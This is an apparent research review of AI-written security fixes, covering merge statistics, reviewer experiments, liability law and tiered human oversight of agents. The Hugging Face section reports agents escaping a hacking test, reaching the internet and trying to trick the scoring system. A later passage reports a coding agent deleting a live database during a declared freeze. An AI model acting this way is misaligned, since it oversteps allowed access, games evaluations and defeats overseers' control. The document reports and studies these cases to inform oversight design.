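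Siddiq and colleagues found that maintainers merged security-related changes less often than others and took longer over them, which the researchers interpret as closer scrutiny. The 675 pull requests show little sign that maintainers were stricter about security. Maintainers merged more of the agents' ordinary bug fixes in the same data (65.0%), but this seems to be mostly because a different mix of agents wrote them. Codex, whose changes maintainers usually accept, wrote more than half of the bug fixes and only about a fifth of the security changes. If the bug fixes had come from the same mix of agents as the security changes, their merge rate would have been about 54%, almost the same as for security.

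Rabbi and colleagues also scanned the code before and after each change with Semgrep, a tool that searches for patterns associated with security flaws. It found new problems in 104 of the 675 pull requests (15.4%). The most common were:

- inefficient search patterns, which an attacker can slow to a crawl with the right input (36% of the warnings)
- command injection, where an attacker's text ends up as a command that the system runs (13%)
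- path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder (10%)

The first of these is less typical than it looks, because a few changes produced most of the warnings. Of the 306 warnings about search patterns, 289 came from Copilot changes that maintainers rejected, and only 15 of the rejected Copilot changes had any warnings.

In the study, Semgrep flagged such weaknesses in about 14% of the merged changes and 13% of the rejected ones. If reviewers were screening out these weaknesses, the rejected changes should have had the higher rate. The rate was 24% among changes still open, so some maintainers may have been hesitating over the riskier ones. Semgrep also raises false alarms, and reviewers may have correctly dismissed some of its warnings. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the decision to merge depended on flaws an automatic scan can find.

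It is also unclear whether people would have introduced fewer flaws. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared agents' pull requests with people's and found no type of weakness that was reliably more common in the agents' code overall. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's.

The main predictors of acceptance were the submitter's record and the project's usual acceptance rate. Maintainers were much more likely to merge a change if the account that opened it had a good record or if the project accepted most changes. Other things being equal, changes that included test code had about half the odds of acceptance as those without it. Rabbi and colleagues suspect that the agents' tests were unconvincing, although a change that needs new tests may also be harder to get right.

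Agents' pull requests were not merged more often when their commit messages, the notes that accompany each step of a change, were clear. The researchers classified 2,823 of these messages by whether they included both what had changed and why. About 46% of the messages with both belonged to merged pull requests, compared with 58% of the rest. Most of this gap comes from two agents, so it isn't evidence that maintainers prefer poor explanations. Codex wrote mostly poor messages and had most of its work merged, while Devin wrote mostly good ones and had less than half merged. For the other three agents together, the figures are 48% and 50%. Reviewers may have ignored the messages, which would be reasonable if they had learned that an agent can describe a bad patch as fluently as a good one.

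### Why maintainers turn fixes down

*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examines the 8,106 bug fixes in AIDev. Maintainers merged 65.0%, closed 26.1% without merging them and left 8.9% open. The merge rate ranged from 82% for Codex to 42% for Copilot. The researchers read 326 of the closed pull requests to find out why they weren't merged. The table lists the main reasons beside those for the 219 closed security changes, although the two teams' categories don't match exactly.

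| Reason for closing | Security-related changes | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 38.8% | 4.0% |
| Nobody had worked on it for some time | 12.3% | 9.2% |
| Someone had already solved the problem another way | 5.0% | 22.1% |
| The change was wrong, incomplete or broke something | 10.5% | 15.3% |
| Tests failed (or, for security changes, were too few) | 4.1% | 18.1% |

The large difference in the top row probably has more to do with how the researchers looked for reasons than with how the maintainers behaved. Alam and colleagues searched the code, the history and linked discussions for a reason, whereas Rabbi and colleagues recorded the reason as unknown when no reviewer had commented. Maintainers were rarely openly hostile to AI, and gave distrust of AI-written code as the reason for closing about four of the 219 security changes.

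Technical reasons, including failures to build or deploy, together account for 39% of the closed bug fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that another study, by Peralta and colleagues, found that 35.7% of rejected pull requests were clearly the agent's fault. A rejection is therefore usually weak evidence that the patch was bad.

A merge is also weak evidence that a patch is good. If agents submit 100 patches, 35 of them wrong, and maintainers merge 65, careful review might have caught every wrong patch. But choosing 65 at random would produce the same merge rate and let through about 23 wrong ones. Merge data can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show which patches were wrong. Later repairs reveal some of the mistakes, but only those that somebody noticed. Agents' merged changes need such repairs somewhat more often than people's do.

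The same problem affects comparisons between human and AI reviewers. Among the 3,109 pull requests studied in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), maintainers merged 68% of those that only people had reviewed and 45% of those that only AI tools had reviewed. The paper concludes that human involvement substantially improves outcomes. That may be true, for instance because a person can help an agent finish the job. But people may also choose to review changes they already want, and a higher merge rate is an improvement only if the extra patches are sound.

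### The cost of reviewing

The widely repeated claim that review time rises by 91% when teams adopt AI comes from Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work. For its *AI Productivity Paradox Report 2025*, Faros analysed activity logs from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

The 91% covers all of a team's pull requests, not just those that AI wrote. Most of the developers were using only autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a person types, so the figure doesn't measure what happens when agents submit finished patches. Logs like these also typically record how long a pull request stays in review, including time spent waiting in a queue, so reviewers may not have worked 91% longer.

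The average size of pull requests also grew by 154%. If this figure and the increase in review time are both accurate, reviewers spent about a quarter less time on each line of code. Teams may have taken longer to approve each change while checking it less thoroughly, which would be worse than the increase in review time alone suggests.

Faros's 2026 report covers 22,000 developers and more than 4,000 teams, and its figures are more dramatic. According to Faros, the median time in review rose by 441.5% and the wait for a first review by 156.6%. Merges without any review, by a person or an AI, rose by 31.3%. Faros thinks reviewers can't keep up. That is plausible, but the summary doesn't give the original rate of unreviewed merges. If the 31.3% is a rise in their number and not in their share of all merges, roughly half of it could come from developers merging more pull requests.

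Both reports compare periods of low and high AI use without a control group, so other changes between those periods could have contributed to the results. Faros also sells a product meant to address the problems it describes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a more modest estimate from Zhong and colleagues, who examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This estimate counts rounds rather than hours, but it does suggest that AI-written changes need more work from reviewers, even if the true increase is far below 91%.

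### curl and OpenSC

Maintainers have to fit reviewing patches around their other work, including handling vulnerability reports. After a flood of such reports, curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. The bounty had paid people for finding vulnerabilities. According to SRLabs, which draws on posts by curl's leader, Daniel Stenberg, he wanted fewer low-quality reports and less work checking them. SRLabs links the wider problem to AI tools, which make plausible reports easy to write without reducing the work maintainers must do to check them.

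The project also tried receiving reports through GitHub. On February 25, Stenberg announced that it would go back to HackerOne, a service for handling vulnerability reports, without restoring the payments. GitHub's system hadn't met curl's needs. The project wanted to discuss reports without leaking details through notification emails, keep track of who sent bad ones, ban repeat offenders, and publish invalid reports clearly marked as such.

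Ending the bounty removed a reason to send bad reports, but someone still has to read each report. The features curl asked for make that work easier. SRLabs doesn't say how many reports arrived before and after, so its account doesn't establish how well either change worked. Most of Anthropic's AI-generated findings that outside firms checked were real, though Anthropic's programme is far more selective than a project that accepts reports from anyone.

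Pressure from reports can also influence which patches maintainers accept. OpenSC is an open-source library for smart cards. Its developers discussed replacing `strcat`, a C function that joins two pieces of text without checking that there is room for the result. According to the proposal, `strcat` attracts attention from code scanners and people filing CVEs. Eli Schwartz, writing on a security mailing list, took this to mean that the maintainers wanted to stop the reports and didn't necessarily think the change made the software safer. If he is right, maintainers may sometimes merge a "security fix" to stop reports.

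### Can reviewers spot a bad patch?

Microsoft's trial with planted errors measured how many wrong verdicts its analysts caught. A similar experiment on patches would give experienced reviewers a mix of sound and faulty AI-written security fixes and count how many faulty ones they approve. Nobody seems to have published one. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares eight closely related studies of how people trust and review AI-generated code, and none of them includes such a test.

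The closest study to this question is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an experiment with 385 participants. Each reviewed a set of changes that included a suggested revision, which they could accept or reject. The experiment varied whether the suggestion was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed the suggestion to a person or an AI. Participants accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

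In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals reviewing four short Python files. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI called CodeForgeAI. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference had to come from the label.

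Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer for the more complex passages. But their eyes moved about the same distance between points as before, which the researchers take as a sign that participants read no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, and earlier research found that people who look longer at faulty code tend to find more bugs. However, Khojah and colleagues did not count the faults participants found, and had told them they wouldn't. The extra time may have improved the reviews, or participants may have spent it worrying about the label.

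Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% said they needed more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. If doubts remained after a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Respondents were also less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes and more inclined to work through the critical cases themselves.

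That would be a sensible way to review a security patch, since a patch that fixes only the symptom can pass every existing test. But the survey only records what people say they do. In the two experiments, an AI label did not clearly change people's decisions or how thoroughly they read, and in the shared GitHub projects people commented on agents' and humans' work about equally often. Neither experiment used security patches or gave reviewers days to run the code, so real maintainers may do better.

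The effect of complexity is the more worrying result, because the models in 1Password's study often left part of the flaw in place when the repair was complex. Human review may therefore be weakest on the patches most likely to be incomplete.

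## Who answers for a faulty AI fix?

Some bad patches will get past any reviewer. Suppose an AI agent repairs the login code of an online shop and an engineer approves the patch, but a thief gets in through a gap the patch left open and copies the customers' records. The engineer, the shop, the company that sells the agent and the developer of the agent's model all contributed to the failure. The customers will want to know which of them has to remedy the harm.

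### The argument for human responsibility

Trent, a security blogger, writes in *Don’t Anoint the Agents* (2026): "Delegating a task to an agent does not delegate the accountability." He doubts that a board, regulator or victim will ever accept "the model decided" as an explanation.

The argument behind this view starts from what answering for a failure involves:

1. Someone has to explain what went wrong.
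2. Someone has to bear a penalty, which gives others in the same position a reason to be careful.
3. Someone has to compensate the people who were harmed.
4. Someone has to change the practice that led to the failure.

An AI system can't pay a fine or compensate anyone because it is not a legal person. Unlike people and companies, it can't own property, sign contracts or be sued. A developer can withdraw a model that performs badly, but the developer bears the cost.

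The other two steps are less clear-cut. A model can write an account of its own mistake, but the account may or may not match what it did, and a court can't question the model under oath. An agent can add a test that would catch the same mistake next time, but it has no authority to delay a product launch or hire more reviewers, which may be what the shop needs.

A commentary in SC Media, a security trade publication, argues that facing consequences for failure makes safety a real engineering requirement. After Boeing's 737 MAX failed, the company, its leaders and its shareholders faced consequences. Software companies have mostly escaped such consequences, partly because their licences offer the product "as is" and disclaim liability for harm.

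### Does a person have to check every fix?

The four steps don't require a person to read a patch before release. A company can be sued, it can usually pay far more than one of its engineers could, and its managers can change how it works. A carmaker answers for a faulty brake even if machines made and tested the part.

A company that has to pay for failures can decide for itself when a human check is worth the money. A review is worthwhile when

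cost of the review < reduction in the chance of failure × loss from a failure.

American courts sometimes use a similar comparison, the Hand formula, to decide whether someone was negligent. In an invented example, a review costs $50, one patch in ten is bad, and reviewers catch half of the bad ones. Reviewing 100 patches then costs $5,000 and stops five bad ones, so it pays if a bad patch does more than $1,000 of damage on average. The shop should clearly review its login code, but perhaps not a tool that books its meeting rooms.

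The shop will review too little if someone else bears the loss, such as customers who are robbed but never sue. The SC Media commentary therefore argues that neither AI vendors nor the companies that use their products should be able to disclaim all responsibility for foreseeable harm. It favours a negligence standard, which would make a vendor liable for known and foreseeable failures that it chose not to address. It also wants insurers to price the risk, as they did when they made multi-factor login a condition of cover.

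Liability also works badly when there is nobody to sue, as with many volunteer projects, or when money can't repair the harm. Checking the fix carefully beforehand matters more in those cases.

The need for an explanation also gives some support to human review. Trent wants a log of what the agent saw, what it planned, which tools it used and who allowed it to continue. The log would help the shop reconstruct what happened. But if nobody at the shop ever understood the login code or the patch, they may not be able to work out from the log why the repair was inadequate. That is a good reason to have someone who understands the most important code, though not necessarily to have someone read every change to it.

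The accountability argument therefore shows that a person or an organisation must be liable for AI fixes. If its supporters also want a person to approve each fix, they need evidence that this approval catches enough errors to justify the effort.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

The main objection to naming a responsible reviewer is that the reviewer may have had no real chance to prevent the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly take the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

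One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected while the speed readings were unreliable. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. The engineer at the shop could end up in a similar position. If she had 40 patches to approve that afternoon, knowing that she approved the bad one does little to explain why it got through.

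Ben Green makes a related objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), based on 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies then do harm by making a flawed system look safe and shifting responsibility from the agencies and vendors that chose it to the staff who operate it. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system. Microsoft's phishing trial, in which analysts missed many of the AI's planted errors, suggests his worry applies to security work too.

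Defenders of personal responsibility can reply that it makes people more careful. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list accountability for the outcome among the factors that affect automation bias. They cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But accountability can only make a reviewer try harder, not give her more time or a better knowledge of the codebase.

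A better reply is to hold someone more senior responsible. SC Media's commentary argues that an organisation which gives an agent unrestricted access to its live databases, without approval steps or monitoring, has made a business decision, and that its executives should answer for the consequences. In the shop's case, the responsible person would be whoever decided that one engineer could approve 40 patches in an afternoon. This largely answers Elish's objection in a company, where managers control the workload, but it doesn't help a volunteer maintainer who has no manager.

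### What GitHub and the Linux kernel promise

In November 2026, Help Net Security asked GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira who would be responsible if an AI patch fixed one flaw and introduced another without anyone noticing: the developer who merged it, the security team that had turned on the tool, or GitHub. Oliveira replied that GitHub is "accountable for the quality of the fixes we suggest" and that customers decide what gets merged, as with any other code change.

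This answer covers only part of accountability. GitHub accepts responsibility for improving its tool, which it regularly tests against real vulnerabilities. Oliveira did not mention compensation, so the customer would presumably bear the loss from a faulty fix unless a contract provided otherwise.

Customers also answer for the fixes they merge, but GitHub chooses the model that writes them and can replace it. GitHub makes that choice by weighing cost against capability on its internal benchmarks. Asked whether customers have a say, Oliveira said that GitHub documents the choice, but did not offer them a say in it. This arrangement is reasonable if customers can judge each patch as well as they judge their colleagues' code. A company that bought the tool because it was years behind on its security alerts may not have the staff to do so.

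The Linux kernel documentation requires the person who submits AI-assisted code to review and sign it, make sure it complies with the licence, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 maintainers' meeting, where the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus. The maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, and Levin promised to write this down but not to enforce it.

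A contributor's "full responsibility" for a patch is mostly to the project rather than to its users. Other developers will expect the contributor to explain the patch and repair what it broke, and may stop trusting someone who can't. By adding the "Signed-off-by" tag, contributors certify under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, but not that the code works. The kernel's licence also disclaims liability for damage as far as the law allows, so a user who loses data because of a bad patch would have little hope of getting compensation from the person who signed it.

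In the Linux kernel documentation released with Linux 7.0, contributors were also asked to disclose AI use by adding an "Assisted-by" tag that named the tool and its version. A July 2026 proposal, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, was to delete the section on this tag but keep the human's duties. By November the section was gone. The page still refers contributors to separate guidelines on AI-generated content.

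The current version instead requires an AI assistant to state explicitly when it could not build a fix, test it or reproduce the bug. This is more useful to a reviewer, who then at least knows which checks are missing before taking responsibility for the patch.

### European law

Three EU laws bear on AI-written fixes, and they differ in whom they cover and when they apply.

| Law | Who has duties | Main duty | When it applies |
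|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems | Make effective human oversight possible and assign capable people to it | December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems; August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Repair vulnerabilities and report those that attackers are using | September 11, 2026 for reporting; December 11, 2027 for most other duties |
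| Revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some other businesses in the supply chain | Compensate people harmed by defective products, including software | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |

The AI Act deals most directly with oversight. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier believe is the first cognitive bias named in EU law. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement partly addresses Elish's concern, since it rules out an overseer with no power to intervene.

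These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The law firm Cooley dates the amendment to July 24. National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems, and Leaseurope, a trade association, gives both.

Even in 2027, Article 14 will probably not cover most AI tools that write patches or sort alerts. The Act reserves the high-risk label for listed uses, such as hiring, credit assessment and the safety of critical infrastructure. Its introductory notes exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity from the infrastructure category. The law may therefore require human oversight of a hospital's diagnostic AI but not of the agent that patches the hospital's servers.

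Where the duty does apply, it will be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier write that one bad decision doesn't prove automation bias, because a careful person can also make a mistake. An investigator would need to examine many decisions, or have an expert review the conditions and look for signs such as overly quick approvals. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty by just adding a warning to the instructions. They note that the law gives the provider the explicit duty concerning automation bias, although the deployer controls the workload and working conditions that help cause it.

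The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to repair vulnerabilities without delay, but it doesn't require a person to write or approve the repair. Manufacturers must also test their products regularly and normally provide security updates for at least five years. When they learn that attackers are using a flaw, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The Act doesn't cover volunteers who publish open-source software without commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds their code into a product must deal with flaws in that code.

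The revised Product Liability Directive comes closest to the carmaker's position. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer remains liable for updates under its control and for failing to supply updates that safety requires, so it can't escape liability by blaming the AI that wrote a patch or by leaving a dangerous flaw unpatched. It also can't use a licence to exclude this liability.

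However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury or the loss of private data. The online shop could not use it to recover its lost sales, so its contract with the vendor would matter more. It is also less clear whether an injured person could claim against the company whose AI wrote the patch, since the tool is not part of the finished product.

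### The US commitments on auditors

The United States has no comparable federal law, but the largest AI companies have made voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: a company monitors its most advanced models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a board committee oversees the rest.

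On December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

The accord places responsibility on the organisation. An auditor would examine whether a company's controls keep its models from entering systems they shouldn't, but would not inspect individual patches. If auditors find real weaknesses and boards act on them, audits could do more than having a person sign off on each change. But the companies hire the auditors, and the accord is not legally binding. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that President Trump called it "morally binding". The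 accord's text leaves open the possibility that the commitments will become law later.

### Who answered for the Hugging Face break-in?

The aftermath of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how companies, outside researchers and governments assign responsibility when AI agents do harm. The break-in was caused by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability, not by a faulty AI fix.

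People had several chances to stop the agents. OpenAI's technical report records that one of the company's teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, when they should have been able to do neither. On June 27, an alert led responders to a test run that was misusing an internal server, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. After the server failed in early July, staff closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. The next day, agents found a different flaw and got out again. The human response had closed the known routes but left others open, much as a symptom fix does.

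OpenAI investigated with advice from the security firm CrowdStrike and, according to OpenAI (2026), oversight from its own Safety and Security Committee. It also brought in METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly.

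The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they write that the report notes any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly because they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

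The agreement limited the outsiders to studying the agents' behaviour. In a shorter account, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the questions left out included how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked. The outsiders therefore explained why the agents attacked, but the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why its staff did not stop them sooner.

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that there were weaknesses in how it handled early warnings. It had not applied the monitoring it used elsewhere to these tests, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It now requires such monitoring for tool-using training and tests of its more capable models, and has put its largest planned training run on hold.

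OpenAI has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need a reason to do so. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person, which would leave people responsible for the rule rather than for each decision.

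State governments intervened. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states seeking answers. California sued OpenAI on November 16. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

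California claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's law against unfair business practices, partly by making misleading statements about safety. A company spokesperson responds in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines may matter much less. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts them at $2,500 per defendant for each violation, and OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. If 80 cases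 counted as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations, for instance by treating each misleading statement separately.

The suit names OpenAI's foundation and its operating company as defendants. It leaves room to add others, but so far it does not name the on-call staff who let the June run continue. Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, so in this case the person nearest the controls has not taken the blame for the company's failure.

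## How can human oversight be arranged so that it catches errors?

An organisation that is responsible for its AI agents has to decide where to direct limited human attention. Most published schemes sort actions into tiers, from the lowest, where a person does the work, to the highest, where the agent acts alone. In between, a person either approves each action or watches the agent and can step in.

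### Which actions can run unattended?

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes five levels of autonomy and five considerations for choosing among them: how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, whether a person has time to review the action first, whether there is a check independent of the agent, and whether an attacker could influence the agent's input. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. The table gives some examples.

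| Action | Most autonomy allowed | What makes it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicate alerts and rank the rest | Agent acts alone | Nothing changes on the network |
| Block an internet address | Agent acts within preset limits, and people audit a sample | The block expires by itself |
| Release an AI-written patch | Agent acts within preset limits, and people audit a sample | A few machines get it first, and rollback is automatic |
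| Merge AI-written login or encryption code | A person approves each change | The reviewer forms a view before reading the agent's reasons |
| Change what the software is required to do | People decide | The agent may only draft |

An accident in 2025 shows why being able to undo an AI agent's actions matters more than giving it instructions. A coding agent deleted a company's live database even though the company had declared a freeze on changes. The data was restored from a stored snapshot. The agent's vendor then separated test data from live data, improved rollback and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

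Other designs also consider how far a mistake could spread. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), an agent can change things freely in a developer's test environment but needs approval in the live system, where it may never delete anything. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent for security operations centers that takes only reversible steps on its own, such as cutting off a login session. It must write a script to undo each step, and it tests the step on a simulated copy of the network to catch problems such as disconnecting a server that other systems need. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) also considers how severe a finding is and how confident the AI is in it. Actions in its top tier need a named person's approval and a recorded reason.

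The cost of an error can also set the point at which a person gets involved. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard formula for the probability of an attack above which an alert should go to an analyst:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an analyst should check any alert with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being a real attack. That includes an alert that is 90% likely to be harmless. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested this on recorded network traffic, using fixed rules in place of analysts.

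The formula works only if the AI's stated probabilities are accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used an AI model's confidence to decide which questions people should answer. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and only 8.9% of the questions were ones that people got right and the model got wrong. The participants were online recruits answering general questions, so security experts might add more. Still, the result is a reason to base tiers on what an action can do rather than how sure the agent sounds.

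### What happened when teams tried tiers

Ghanem proposes a scheme but does not test it. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of another scheme in simulated attacks on a port. The AI assistant began by advising analysts and gradually took on routine actions, while people kept approving the important ones. The share of false alarms fell from 70% to 35%, and the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts sometimes had to reverse a block the assistant had imposed by mistake. The paper calls the assistant's misclassifications rare but gives no count of them or of missed attacks, so the trial is better evidence that the scheme speeds up responses than that its oversight catches errors.

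Their formula for the right amount of autonomy also has a flaw:

autonomy = 1 − (*aC* + *bR*)(1 − *T*)

*C* is the task's complexity, *R* is its risk and *T* is trust in the AI, all between 0 and 1, and *a* and *b* are weights. If the weights are 0.5 each and trust is 0.9, even a task with the highest possible complexity and risk gets an autonomy score of 0.9, which counts as full autonomy on the paper's scale. An agent with a good record on routine work could therefore be allowed to wipe a server unsupervised.

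The largest deployment is outside security. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair network faults at Microsoft's cloud business, where Malik works. An agent earns more freedom for one type of fault at a time and loses it automatically if its failure rate rises. The system blocks any repair that could affect too many devices. According to Malik, it resolves over 90% of well-understood faults without a person, takes unnecessary action in under 5% of cases, and has caused no harm that customers noticed. Malik doesn't report how many incidents these percentages cover. Unlike network repair, security work also involves attackers who would try to deceive the agent.

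One of Malik's criteria for promoting an agent is how rarely people override it. This is risky, because people also stop overriding an agent when they stop checking it. Ghanem, by contrast, concludes that a reviewer who never overrides an agent known to make mistakes isn't reviewing. A company would need to know the agent's real error rate to tell whether a low override rate means that the agent is reliable or that people aren't checking it.

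### What two layers of review might catch

We can roughly estimate how much an AI reviewer and a human reviewer might achieve together. Le and colleagues found that about 33% of Claude Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the known attack failed the developer's test, so we assume that of 100 such AI-written patches, 33 are wrong and 67 are correct. For the AI reviewer, we use the rates that Shen, Zhang and Wang measured for Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, which accepted 45% of wrong patches and rejected 6% of correct ones.

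- Wrong patches accepted: 33 × 0.45 ≈ 15
- Correct patches accepted: 67 × 0.94 ≈ 63

The AI reviewer accepts 78 patches, and about one in five of them is still wrong. Suppose a person then reads all 78, catches half of the wrong ones and rejects no correct ones.

| Stage | Correct patches left | Wrong patches left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 67 | 33 | 33% |
| After the AI reviewer | 63 | 15 | 19% |
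| After the human reviewer | 63 | 7 or 8 | 11% |

At 15 minutes per patch, the person works for almost 20 hours and stops seven or eight bad patches, or about two and a half hours for each. Without the AI reviewer, the same person would read all 100 patches and still accept 16 or 17 wrong ones, about 20% of those accepted. In this example, the AI reviewer alone also gets the share of wrong patches down to about a fifth, and using both reviewers roughly halves that.

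The numbers only illustrate the method, because the patch failure rate comes from security-relevant bugs and the AI reviewer's rates come from ordinary ones. The human catch rate is invented and may be too high, since wrong patches that an AI reviewer misses may also be harder for a person to catch. If the person catches only a quarter of them, 15% of the accepted patches are wrong. The result also depends on how many patches are wrong before review. On PatchBench, the strict benchmark by Shen and colleagues, 39% of the best agent's attack-stopping patches failed a later test. If 39% were wrong before review, 23% of the patches would still be wrong after the AI review.

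### Evidence that a reviewer can confirm

A reviewer will catch more errors if checking takes less work. In the university SOC, screenshots of the AI's searches let analysts confirm a result quickly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* applies the same idea to actions. The agent's request for approval shows the exact command and the result of a dry run, which lists what would change. The approval covers only that command and soon expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else.

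An agent that writes a patch could also supply an input that makes the old code fail and the new code give the right answer, and state which levels of checks the patch has passed. A reviewer can run the input in seconds. This confirms that the patch works on that input, but the reviewer still has to look for what the patch missed.

Written explanations are harder to confirm. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to judge alerts. Each alert came with an AI's recommendation and one of four kinds of explanation, and each person saw four alerts with each kind.

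| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| How confident the AI is | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| A short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the AI's verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The gap between the bottom two rows could be due to chance. From the third kind of explanation, an analyst might learn, for example, that the alert would have ranked lower if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats, and the analyst can check that list. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices tended to accept them uncritically.

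Everyone in the experiment had an explanation to work with, so the results don't show that any of the four explanations is better than none. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also doesn't separate the alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong. People may have scored higher just because a better explanation persuaded them to follow good advice.

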